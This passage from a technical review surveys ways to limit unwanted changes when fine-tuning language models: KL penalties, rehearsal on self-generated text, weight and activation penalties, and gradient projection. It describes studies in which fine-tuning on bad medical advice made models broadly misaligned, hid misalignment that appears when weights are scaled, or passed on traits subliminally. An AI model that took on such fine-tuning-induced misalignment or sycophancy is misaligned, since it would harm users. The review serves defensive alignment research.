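The gap between the KL penalty and mixing surprised a commenter on the post. If the anchor answers had come from the base model, training on them would, on average, push the tuned model towards the base model's distribution, so the penalty should amount to giving those examples more weight. The commenter also asked how training on helpful and harmless answers could make a model less aligned.

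Azarbal and colleagues replied that the base model had not written the anchor answers. With mixing, the model learns the patterns of somebody else's text, while the penalty only compares the fine-tuned model with the base model on that text. The data set pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and they also suspected that some preferred answers were better than their partners but still not good. A penalty largely avoids this problem because it does not train the model to imitate the answers.

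The reply is convincing within its scope, and it limits what the experiment shows. The penalty did better than mixing in other people's text, but might not beat mixing in the base model's own answers. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that rerunning the comparison with such answers would be worthwhile.

### Narrow and general solutions

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment that closely parallels the example of two ways to lower the task loss. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

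They first tried to confine the misalignment to medical advice by mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when one-sixth of the data was bad medical advice. They had to dilute the bad advice to one-twelfth of the data to eliminate misaligned answers to general questions, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had effectively not learned the task.

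A KL penalty worked much better. GPT-4o created the anchors by rewriting each medical example as a closely parallel one in another field, such as finance, with a correct and an incorrect answer. The penalty measured divergence on a mixture of both kinds of answer, so it also held the model to the base model's behaviour partway through a bad answer. The best model trained this way gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

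They then asked why ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce this narrow solution. They trained narrow and general versions of three kinds of small addition to the model: a rank-1 adapter, a rank-32 adapter and a steering vector, which is a fixed vector added to the model's activations. To measure efficiency, they scaled each addition up and down and recorded the loss on the medical data. The general versions reached a lower loss, usually with smaller weights. To measure stability, they replaced part of each addition with random noise, and the loss rose faster for the narrow versions. When they removed the penalty from narrow models and continued training on the medical data, the models reverted to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

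One commenter objected that the difference in loss is expected, because the narrow models were trained with an extra term that does nothing to improve the fit to the medical data. The objection is fair, and it makes the loss comparison weak evidence on its own. The reversion is stronger evidence, because once the penalty was removed, only the task loss drove the training, and it moved the models away from a solution that already gave bad medical advice reliably.

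In the discussion, one of the researchers suggested a reason. A narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and cross-entropy penalises rare mistakes heavily. Suppose a general model always gives a probability of 0.90 to the bad token it was trained to produce, while a narrow model gives it 0.95 on the 95% of questions it recognises as medical and 0.01 on the other 5%. The average probabilities are about the same, but the general model's average loss is 0.11 and the narrow model's is 0.28. Another commenter doubted that a good model would misjudge the subject so often, since it could treat doubtful cases as medical. A third replied that the model would only have to be slightly unsure, as with a question about jaw pain that could be medical or dental. Nobody in the discussion had tested the idea.

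Turner and colleagues also found that the general solution was about twice as far from the base model as the narrow one, on both general and medical questions. They hadn't expected the difference on medical questions. It suggests that the invented example understated how well penalties on task data can work, since these would also have penalised the general solution more than the narrow one.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) cite a later paper by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that also argues that broad misalignment is easier to produce than the task-specific kind, but they doubt that there is a single general solution. They trained models on different data sets and compared the directions in the models' activations that separate misaligned answers from ordinary ones. In an Olmo model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice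 had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. If fine-tuning on different data produces different kinds of broad misalignment, an anchor set that blocks one kind may not block another.

### Which prompts to use as anchors

Azarbal and colleagues found that protection depended on how closely the anchors resembled the cases where the model would otherwise fail. In the arithmetic experiment, only corrections of wrong answers about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong answers on that subject, while corrections about more distant subjects did not. They call the general pattern anecdotal.

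They also studied it in a toy problem, though they mixed in extra training examples instead of using a KL penalty. They taught a Gemma model to colour points on a plane according to each point's position and an accompanying word. They then retrained it with the rule reversed for words naming positive emotions, and accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category, such as food, restored the right answers for that word but helped little elsewhere. With five words from a category, the benefit spread to others. Words for negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the retrained words, recovered slowest. Random strings of letters recovered fastest, but they had followed a different colour rule from the start, so distance in meaning may not be the only reason.

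Li and colleagues' work supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Before training, they measured the distance from each of 822 test prompts to the training data in the base model's activations. The nearer a prompt was to the training data, the more malicious the tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation for single prompts is probably weaker. Open-ended prompts also tended to be nearer to the three bad-advice datasets, which could explain part of the correlation for those datasets but not for insecure code.

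If drift is largest near the task, the most useful anchors should be prompts that are close to the task but on which the developer wants no change. Turner and colleagues' anchors fit that description well, since they kept the form of the medical examples and changed only the subject. This might help explain why their penalty eliminated misaligned answers to general questions, while Azarbal and colleagues still saw a trade-off when using a few hundred general-purpose examples. The two groups used different models and penalty strengths, so the comparison is only suggestive.

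Such anchors require the developer to know what the task covers. When the aim is to preserve all other behaviour, a penalty on ordinary conversations may be enough. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes how Qwen3-8B learned to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change its own response. The researchers wanted the model's normal behaviour to stay fixed, because otherwise the training labels would no longer match it. They applied a KL penalty on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, for only 1% of the training samples. On held-out conversations, the tuned model's divergence from the base was 0.03, presumably an average per token, which they compare to the effect of compressing the weights from 16 bits to 4. The model also kept its ability to reason before answering, which ordinary fine-tuning on the same data damaged. However, its predictions did not become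 more accurate. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and the new skill was easy to separate from ordinary chat because it consisted of answering yes or no to a distinctive follow-up question.

### Choosing β

Published values of β differ by many orders of magnitude. Turner and colleagues got their best narrow steering vector with a coefficient of one million. Riché, Tan and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026). *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on mathematics and then on chat, with the penalty applied to 512 of the old mathematics prompts and not to the chat data. The best β was 1 for one direction of the KL divergence and 0.001 for the other. Values far from these either limited learning of the new task or allowed more forgetting.

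Numbers like these don't transfer between projects, because the right β depends on the direction of the divergence, the anchors, how much task loss separates the competing solutions, and whether the program averages the divergence per token or sums it over responses. A developer therefore has to try several values and measure both task performance and behaviour on unrelated prompts.

Measuring the finished model's behaviour may not be enough. When Turner and colleagues used a smaller penalty coefficient (β), some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but misalignment appeared when the trained weights were multiplied by a factor larger than one. These models had learned the general solution too weakly for it to show in their answers. With larger coefficients, scaling up the weights did not bring out misalignment. This test takes little compute and is probably worth running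 when β is chosen by looking for zero misaligned answers in the evaluation.

No value of β helps if the developer wants the model to change on the anchor prompts. Riché and colleagues argue that experiments with a narrow task make the KL penalty look better than it is, because no generalisation is wanted in them and any method that limits it does well. In one test, they fine-tuned a model on dangerous sports advice in French, and wanted it to speak French everywhere without becoming malicious. A penalty on neutral English prompts opposes both changes, and it can oppose the switch to French more strongly, as the earlier comparison of 6.9 nats with 1.34 showed. Across nine such tests, the KL penalty did worst overall among four existing methods, even though they picked its best coefficient separately for each test.

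### A penalty that fades during training

The penalties described so far keep the same strength throughout training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) proposes liminal training, which uses a penalty that weakens as training proceeds. It is meant to counter subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. For example, a teacher model is told that it loves dragons and then writes solutions to school mathematics problems. Even when the researchers remove every solution that mentions dragons, a student model trained on the rest becomes more likely to name the dragon as its favourite animal.

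Their penalty is KL(base || tuned) on the task data, not on anchor prompts. Its coefficient stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. The penalty therefore works against learning the task at first, like any task-data penalty, but later lets the model fit the task freely.

The experiments covered five models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. With mathematics solutions as the training data, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.32 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.85. Most of the average rise came from Gemma-3-4B, where liminal training reduced the rise from 13.32 points to 4.14. Accuracy on the mathematics test improved by 23.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 22.2 with liminal training, though Llama-3-8B gained 7.3 points less with liminal training. Stopping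 training when the validation loss levelled off, usually near the end of the first pass, did not prevent the trait from appearing.

In another experiment, Yanagisawa and colleagues tested an easily visible trait by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics solutions in French, then asking it questions in English. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 29.3% on the mathematics test, and the language classifier labelled 5.5% of its answers as French, some of them wrongly.

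| Penalty on the task data | Answers in French, average over training | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Full strength for one pass, then fading (liminal) | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

The timing of the penalty evidently matters. A constant penalty kept the model's answers in English but lost most of the gain in mathematics, while a penalty on the first pass alone kept most of that gain. A penalty applied only at the end did badly on both language and mathematics. The French figures are averages over the whole of training, so a late rise could be missed. But with the first-pass penalty, the last two-thirds of training had no penalty, and the average still rose by less than two points. Without any penalty, the model was giving more than 90% of its answers in French within 100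 steps.

This is hard to reconcile with Turner and colleagues' finding that narrow models reverted once the penalty was removed. The difference may be because a model that has learned to solve the problems in English gains little from switching to French for unrelated questions, whereas the general form of misalignment kept lowering the loss on medical advice. The length of training after the penalty ended may also matter. Yanagisawa and colleagues do not identify why an early penalty works. They also could not test liminal training against misalignment transmitted from teacher to student, because they could not reliably produce that transmission in these models.

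## Mixing in general data and the model's own earlier answers

A KL penalty needs the base model's probabilities on the anchor texts at every step. Rehearsal is simpler because the developer mixes general examples into the task data and trains on everything with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, credit the idea to Robins, who proposed it in 1995 after other researchers had found that neural networks lose old skills when they learn new ones. Later versions either replay stored old examples or use a generative model to write substitutes.

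How well rehearsal works depends heavily on where the general examples come from. Azarbal and colleagues got weak results from mixing in answers that the base model had not written. The base model's own text has a useful mathematical property that other text lacks.

### Cross-entropy on the base model's own text

Minimising the cross-entropy loss also minimises KL(data || model), as Lambert showed. Bansal and Sanghavi (2026), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, apply this to texts x sampled from the base model, which gives

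KL(base || tuned) = E[−ln tuned(x)] − E[−ln base(x)].

The first term is the tuned model's ordinary cross-entropy loss on the sampled texts. The second is the base model's entropy, which training cannot change. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount. In the earlier three-token example, the cross-entropy is 0.9275 nats and the entropy is 0.8018 nats, which gives the divergence of 0.126 nats calculated there.

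Rehearsal on text sampled from the base model is thus a KL penalty estimated from samples, and the share of sampled text in the mixture determines the penalty's weight, β. Equal numbers of task examples and sampled texts of similar length correspond roughly to β = 1. Because the base model comes first in this divergence, KL(base ‖ fine-tuned), this rehearsal should protect better against forgetting than against new malicious behaviour.

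If the general examples come from a source other than the base model, the same loss pulls the model towards that source's style, which differs from the style of both the base model and the task data.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that supports this. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing chips. For rehearsal, they used either text generated by the model itself or OLMo 3's pretraining data, because Llama's is not public. A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either text, whereas the results of the ordinary loss depended on the text.

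Even on the base model's own text, the ordinary loss is less efficient than a KL penalty. The two gradients match on average, but the ordinary loss gives a noisier one because it counts only the sampled token as correct. If the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, a KL penalty uses all three numbers at once, while rehearsal needs many samples to convey the same proportions.

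### Sampling from an empty prompt

The derivation concerns whole texts, so it requires text that the model produces without a prompt. Bansal and Sanghavi approximate this by giving the model only the special token that marks the beginning of a text, and they call the output context-free synthetic data. The developer samples this data before training, mixes it with the task data, and computes the loss on every token of the sampled texts. The identity holds only approximately because Bansal and Sanghavi excluded the least likely tokens, which together account for up to 5% of the probability at each position.

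They first tried the method on OLMo-1B, a raw pretrained model, which they trained on 400,000 mathematics examples.

| Training | General ability, average of four tests | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 1.6% |
| Mathematics only | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| With context-free text | 28.2% | 29.3% |
| With the model's own answers to the mathematics questions | 25.1% | 19.7% |
| With part of OLMo's pretraining data | 24.7% | 15.1% |
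| LoRA adapter, rank 256 | 28.2% | 20.2% |
| Penalty on changes in the weights | 27.3% | 28.4% |
| Averaging the weights with the original's | 26.8% | 14.6% |

The context-free result comes from the best of several mixing ratios, which used half as many generated texts as task examples. At the one-to-one ratio used for the other two kinds of added data, the model trained with context-free texts scored 27.4% on general ability and 26.0% on mathematics, still well ahead of the other two. However, nearly all the forgetting appeared in two of the four general tests. On one of the remaining tests, MMLU, the original model scored 24.4%, no better than guessing among four options, so its score had little room to fall.

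Adding the model's own answers to the task questions did badly because, as the identity shows, it amounts to a KL penalty on the task data, which directly opposes the learning. In this case, many of the answers were also wrong. The failure of the pretraining data is more surprising. Bansal and Sanghavi suspect that such data are too noisy. Another reason may be that a model with a billion parameters never matches its pretraining data exactly, so more training on them still changes it.

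The second experiment fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, on about 32,000 medical questions with worked reasoning. The model's average score on three medical tests rose from 41.6% to 48.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 52.5% when context-free text was mixed in. On AIME, a mathematics competition, its score fell from 45.0% to 35.8% with ordinary fine-tuning but rose to 51.7% with the added text, though that gain over the original score is only eight more correct answers out of 120. On a test of graduate-level science, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score by 5.6 points, and adding the text recovered only one of them.

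Rehearsal may have improved the medical scores by preserving the model's tendency to correct itself. The original model's medical answers contained the word "Wait", which usually signals a self-correction, an average of 4.9 times each. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 2.4, while mixing in context-free text reduced it only to 4.2. The word also appeared in the context-free samples, even though no question had prompted them.

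### Letting the model write both questions and answers

Text in the chat format seems a more natural choice for a chat model. In *Talking to Yourself*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with a plausible question. They then fed the question back and recorded the answer. The marker did not work well with Llama 2 models, so they asked those models to write questions about everyday life. They did not filter the dialogues.

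One study mixed 10,000 self-generated dialogues with 10,000 examples of five tasks, including translation and summarisation, and used the mixture to fine-tune five Llama and Qwen chat models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters. The researchers compared this with training on the tasks alone, freezing the model's lowest layers, and mixing in either Alpaca or UltraChat, a large set of chatbot conversations. By the researchers' count, the self-generated dialogues gave the best result in 40 of 50 comparisons of general ability.

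The paper's claim that performance stayed comparable to the original model's is too strong. Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.0% in school mathematics before full fine-tuning and 82.5% after, but Llama-2-7B's score for following precise instructions fell from 44.6% to 25.1%. The dialogues still helped a great deal, since training on the tasks alone cut that score to 0.7%.

The most informative experiment varied the source of the dialogues while always fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which began with 75.8% in school mathematics.

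| Source of the added dialogues | School mathematics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 65.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself | 74.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 72.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 56.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 50.3% |

Adding dialogues from Qwen or Llama 2 gave worse results than adding nothing. Weak mathematics can't explain this for Qwen, which does better on the test than the model being trained. Dialogues from Llama-3-70B, a larger model from the same family, worked almost as well as the model's own, presumably because their style is similar. Outside text can still help. In the same setting, UltraChat kept the score at 70.1%, while Alpaca lowered it to 55.3%.

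Little of the dialogues' benefit came from their mathematical content. GPT-4o classified only 5% of a sample of Llama-3-8B's dialogues as mathematics, logic or programming. When Sun and colleagues removed every such dialogue and retrained, the mathematics score was 73.7%, almost the same as before. When they instead mixed in the mathematics test's training problems, the score dropped sharply at first and had not fully recovered after 240 steps. With self-generated dialogues, it stayed roughly level.

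Sun and colleagues conclude that much apparent forgetting is a change of style, which fits the earlier evidence that Qwen models reason badly in Llama's style. Their theoretical argument is weaker. They divide the gradient of the task loss into a part that changes style and a part that changes content, and argue that adding self-generated text shrinks the style part in proportion to that text's share of the mixture. But while the tuned model still equals the base, text sampled faithfully from the base has an expected gradient of zero, so mixing it in shrinks both parts equally, as a lower learning rate would. The added text starts to pull the model back only after the model has moved.

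Their sampling settings also weaken the link to KL divergence, because the method preserves the base model's typical answers but slowly removes its rarer ones. By default they use a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and then keep only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. These settings turn token probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 into 0.86, 0.14 and zero. A model that learned the sampled text perfectly would never produce the third token, so KL(base || tuned) would be infinite.

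### Reconstructing the missing instruction data

Developers of open models rarely release their instruction-tuning data, and public substitutes may have a different balance of subjects. Ding and Wang try to recover the balance from the model. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct the marker for a user's turn 100,000 times and kept the instructions it wrote. Many were about programming, mathematics and reasoning, which they take as a sign of what the original data contained. Their inference is plausible but impossible to check without the data.

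Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each wrote three answers to every instruction. The three models then graded all nine answers on a five-point scale, and Ding and Wang kept the answer with the highest average grade. They fine-tuned Llama on a mixture of 83% general data and 17% medical questions, and repeated this with eight public datasets in place of their own.

The original model averaged 39.00 on four general benchmarks. The model fine-tuned with the paper's method averaged 39.21, and those fine-tuned on public datasets averaged between 35.91 and 38.81. The largest differences were in hard mathematics, where the original model scored 23.34, the paper's model 23.29, and the models fine-tuned on public datasets between 15.41 and 22.30.

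Most of this seems to come from the instructions. When Llama wrote a single unfiltered answer to each instruction, the average was 38.81, equal to the best public dataset. Choosing the best of three Llama answers raised it to 39.06, and adding the other two models raised it to 39.21. These last two gains are small, and the extra steps make the method less effective at keeping the model close to its base, because the answers no longer follow the base model's distribution. Ding and Wang compare the use of stronger models to distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output.

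There is less evidence for this procedure than for the other two, and it comes from only one model. The main comparison doesn't include a run on the medical data alone, so it can't show how much forgetting there was to prevent. It also has no medical score, so it can't show whether the model learned the task. Failure to learn it would be a serious concern because the general data outnumbered the medical data by almost five to one.

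### Selecting examples by loss gap

The three procedures above treat all general examples as equally useful. *Interleaving++*, from *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, instead looks for examples that would best counteract misalignment.

1. Take several models that earlier fine-tuning on other harmful datasets has already misaligned, along with the original aligned model.
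2. For every question and answer in a general instruction dataset, compute each model's average loss per token on the answer.
3. Average the losses of the misaligned models, and score the example as

   score = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) / (aligned loss + ε).

4. Discard refusals, which the researchers detect by words such as "sorry" and "cannot" among the first ten words.
5. Add the highest-scoring examples to the task data, spread evenly through it. The researchers' usual amount was 5% of the task data, or about 270 examples for 5,400.

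The constant ε stops answers with a very low aligned loss, which are often short, from dominating the ranking. Suppose one answer has an aligned loss of 1.00 and a misaligned loss of 1.30, and a very short one has losses of 0.05 and 0.08. Without ε, the answers score 0.30 and 0.60, even though the short answer's losses differ by only 0.03. If ε is 0.1, they score 0.27 and 0.20.

Refusals need a separate filter. Misaligned models often comply where the aligned model would refuse, so refusals get some of the highest scores. Models tuned with the refusals left in gave more incoherent answers to general questions.

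The numerator of the score is the average log ratio, per token, between the probabilities that the aligned and misaligned models give to an answer. KL(aligned || misaligned) averages the same kind of log ratio over the aligned model's own answers. The procedure therefore picks answers that misalignment has made much less likely, and dividing by the aligned loss favours those that are likely under the aligned model. This may partly make up for using answers from an outside dataset instead of the aligned model's own.

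This selection makes rehearsal more like the trait-targeted methods, because the misaligned models determine which behaviour it protects. If fine-tuning on tax questions also made a model terse, the scores would favour examples that counter terseness only if the misaligned models had become terse too. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that a developer cannot assume one collection of misaligned models represents every kind of misalignment. In one relevant case, however, the procedure reduced misalignment from insecure code even though the scores came from models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice.

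### What the added examples cover

Text sampled from the base model represents each behaviour in proportion to how often the model produces it, which may differ greatly from how much the developer cares about it. If one generated question in 50,000 asks for help with a weapon, 10,000 dialogues will probably contain no such question, and therefore no direct example of the right refusal. Neither Bansal and Sanghavi nor Sun and colleagues measured refusals or misalignment, so their results support using self-generated text to preserve capabilities, but not to keep a model safe.

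Coverage mattered in Azarbal and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, although Sun and colleagues succeeded with dialogues that contained no mathematics. One possible explanation for the difference is that a general shift in style caused the loss of mathematical ability, so any text in the old style could prevent it. The sycophancy came from a pattern that the training data taught directly, and general text contained no counterexamples to it.

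Developers can also choose which abilities the sampled data covers. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a fine-tune of Nemotron 3 Super, a model whose post-training data is public. To keep the abilities they had chosen, the developers combined some of that data with conversations and reasoning that they generated from the unmodified model.

When a model learns several tasks in turn, developers can reuse the prompts from earlier tasks. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the latest checkpoint answer a small number of old prompts, keeps the answers that earn a high task reward, and adds them to the next task's data. Low-scoring answers worked worse than ordinary replay of the old examples, which suggests that the quality of the answers matters as well as whether the model wrote them. Because the answers come from the latest checkpoint rather than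 the original model, small changes at each stage could add up, and after ten tasks the model might be far from the one the developer first approved.

### Cost and overfitting

Rehearsal avoids the extra computation that a KL penalty adds during training, but it requires generating text beforehand and training on more examples. Generation is slow because the model produces one token at a time, but a modest amount of text may be enough. When Bansal and Sanghavi generated only a tenth as many texts as OLMo-1B had task examples, the model still scored 27.6% on general ability and 28.4% on mathematics. When they used twice as many texts as task examples, the mathematics score fell to 22.5%, partly because they kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model saw fewer mathematics problems. Sun and colleagues also saw task performance drop sharply once the ratio of dialogues to task examples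 exceeded 1.25 to one.

Selection by loss gap adds relatively little compute if a developer runs many fine-tuning jobs. *In-Training Defenses* estimates that scoring 10,000 candidates with four 7-billion-parameter models takes 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 GPU-hours for 100 fine-tuning runs. The estimate appears to leave out training the three misaligned models, which would add only 2.4 GPU-hours at 0.8 per run.

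Overfitting is harder to avoid, because the identity between cross-entropy and KL divergence holds on average over everything the base model might write, while the training data are a fixed sample. A model that sees the same 10,000 dialogues three times can lower its loss by memorising them, which moves it away from the base model even though the base model wrote them.

Training a model on its own output can harm it even when the mixture contains no other task. The AI company Thinking Machines reports in *On-Policy Distillation* that fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own answers made it worse at following instructions. The company attributes this to random variation between batches, which moves the model slightly at the start, after which the fixed answers match its current behaviour less and less. A KL penalty on the same texts should reduce this drift, because its gradient is exactly zero when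 the fine-tuned and base models agree, whichever texts are in the batch.

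## Constraining weights, activations and gradients

Rehearsal and the KL penalty both act on a model's outputs. Other methods restrict the weights, the activations or the direction of each update, and rely on this to keep the outputs close to the base model's. A model whose weights haven't changed answers exactly as before, but it is hard to know how far a limited change inside the network can move the outputs. There is a formula for this when the change is small.

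### From weight changes to KL divergence

Let Δ be the list of changes in all the weights, and expand the divergence in powers of Δ. The first-order term is zero, because probabilities sum to one and the gains and losses cancel on average. The second-order term gives

KL(base || tuned) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for every weight. The entry for two weights is the product of the derivatives of an output's log-probability with respect to each weight, averaged over the anchor prompts and the base model's own outputs. Diagonal entries measure how strongly each weight affects the outputs, and off-diagonal entries show whether the effects of two weights reinforce or cancel each other. The formula holds for both directions of the KL divergence, which differ only in higher-order terms.

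Suppose a model has two weights and answers an anchor prompt with "yes" or "no". The log-odds of "yes" are the sum of the weights, and "yes" starts with a probability of 50%. Every entry of F is then 0.25. If both weights rise by 0.5, the formula gives 0.125 nats, close to the exact values of 0.120 for KL(base || tuned) and 0.111 for KL(tuned || base). If one weight rises by 0.5 and the other falls by 0.5, the weights move the same distance from their starting values, but the output doesn't change and the divergence is zero.

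### Elastic weight consolidation and L2-SP

For a model with 8 billion weights, F would have 64 billion billion entries, far too many to store. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, kept only the diagonal, which is one number Fᵢ per weight. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

loss on the new task + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

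where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They compare it to a set of springs, stiffer for the weights that matter more. Dropping the other entries of F has a cost. In the two-weight example with λ = 1, both changes get a penalty of 0.0625. This is half the right value when the weights rise together, and it penalises the opposite movements for a change in output that never happens.

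"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" tested elastic weight consolidation on small networks that classified handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Networks trained without a penalty forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty of equal strength on every weight reduced the forgetting but prevented the networks from learning new tasks well. Elastic weight consolidation reduced the forgetting and still let them learn new tasks. With the same method, a single network learned several Atari games in sequence, though it scored lower than ten networks each trained on one game.

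Kirkpatrick and colleagues also checked the Fisher estimate by adding noise to the weights of a network that had learned one game. Noise confined to changes that should have been harmless according to the estimate lowered the score about as much as noise spread over all the weights in inverse proportion to their estimated importance. So the estimate identifies important weights fairly well but underestimates how much the others matter. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting on digit tasks, but slightly less efficient learning of new tasks.

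Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) proposed a simpler penalty, L2-SP, in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. It is (α/2)‖w − w⁰‖², the squared distance of the weights w from their starting values w⁰, which is equivalent to replacing F with the identity matrix. They wanted to improve accuracy on a new image task with few examples, not to preserve old abilities. They also tried weighting the distance by the diagonal of F, but recommended the plain version as the standard baseline.

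In work on language models, a penalty on weight changes now appears mostly as a baseline, though it sometimes performs respectably, as in Bansal and Sanghavi's experiment on OLMo-1B. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Continual Learning* that the dominant methods in practice are ordinary supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model learns from its own rewrites of the training answers. They object to the older methods because nobody can reconstruct data representative of what a language model saw in pretraining. This objection doesn't rule out Fisher weighting, because F is an average over the base model's own outputs and a developer could estimate it from text the model generates, although the method would still rely on the diagonal approximation.

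### Holding activations near their starting values

Two networks can have very different weights and still give the same outputs, so activations may be a better thing to compare. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, proposed a penalty called LDIFS, which stands for ℓ₂ distance in feature space. With N training examples xᵢ, the loss is

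cross-entropy + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ_tuned(xᵢ) − Φ_base(xᵢ)‖²,

where Φ joins the activations from several layers into one long vector. The penalty needs no anchors, because it uses the same examples as the task.

They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on ten image-classification tasks. To measure forgetting, they trained a linear classifier on the model's activations for other datasets and compared its accuracy before and after fine-tuning. When the task was reading house numbers from photographs, accuracy on the other datasets fell by an average of 8.7 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.1 with L2-SP and 0.3 with LDIFS. Accuracy on the house-number task stayed between 96.5% and 97.5%. LDIFS let the weights move further than L2-SP did but kept the activations closer to the original model's, even on datasets that the penalty never used. It also caused less forgetting in most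 comparisons.

This supports activations over weights as a measure of closeness, at least for image models. However, the test retrains a classifier each time, so it shows that the activations still contain the information, not that the model's own outputs stayed the same. The distance also treats every direction equally. In a language model, a small movement along a direction that determines whether the model complies or refuses could matter more than a large one elsewhere. LDIFS had almost no effect when researchers tried it on emergent misalignment. Some trait-targeted methods instead penalise only selected features linked to misalignment.

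### Gradient projection

Gradient projection leaves the loss alone and edits the updates. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) starts from the fact that moving the weights along the gradient of an output changes that output fastest, while moving them at right angles to it changes the output least. If a is the gradient of the output to protect and g is the gradient of the task loss, the training program replaces g with

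g − (g·a / a·a) a.

Suppose a model has two weights, 4 and 3, and its output on an anchor prompt is their product, 12. The gradient a of that output is (3, 4), and the task gradient g is (2, 1). Then g·a is 10 and a·a is 25, so the program subtracts 0.4a, or (1.2, 1.6), from g, which leaves (0.8, −0.6). With a learning rate of 0.1, the ordinary update gives weights of 3.8 and 2.9 and an anchor output of 11.02. The projected update gives weights of 3.92 and 3.06 and an anchor output of 11.995. The projected step lowers the task loss only about a fifth as much as the ordinary step, so learning is slower.

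The protection also holds only near the current weights. With a learning rate of 1, the projected step gives weights of 3.2 and 3.6, and the output falls to 11.52, because a changes as the weights move. In the earlier formula, an update at right angles to the gradients of all the log-probabilities makes ΔᵀFΔ zero but leaves the higher-order terms.

Protecting many outputs requires storing many gradients. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the memory requirement as N times d numbers for N gradients of a model with d weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per number, one gradient takes 16 gigabytes. The original method also needs a separate gradient for every possible output on every example, which is impractical for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Practical versions therefore approximate the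 protected directions with a much smaller set. Gradient projection did best in Azarbal and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, though that ranking was uncertain.

Safe LoRA and orthogonal LoRA (O-LoRA) take the directions from weights instead of examples. Safe LoRA subtracts the weights of a pretrained model from those of its chat version and treats the difference in each layer as the subspace that safety training used. After fine-tuning, it finds the layers where the adapter's update departs most from that subspace and projects those updates onto it. The method assumes that this difference captures what makes the model safe and that changes within the subspace are harmless. The second assumption is doubtful because a projection keeps movement in either direction along a line, including movement that would undo the safety training.

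O-LoRA learns several tasks in sequence, training a separate adapter for each and penalising a new adapter for using the same directions as earlier ones. It assumes that what the model learned from earlier tasks lies in the subspaces of their adapters. A chat model that learned its manners and refusals through full training has no such adapters, so O-LoRA doesn't directly protect those behaviours. Neither method was among the best performers in Azarbal and colleagues' two experiments.

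### Subspace tuning

Subspace tuning, by Chavan and colleagues, also finds its protected directions without any data. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into pairs of directions. Each pair has an input direction that the layer responds to, an output direction that it produces, and a singular value that gives the strength of the link. The method assumes that existing abilities depend mainly on the strongest pairs. If U and V hold the strongest k output and input directions, it replaces each proposed update ΔW with

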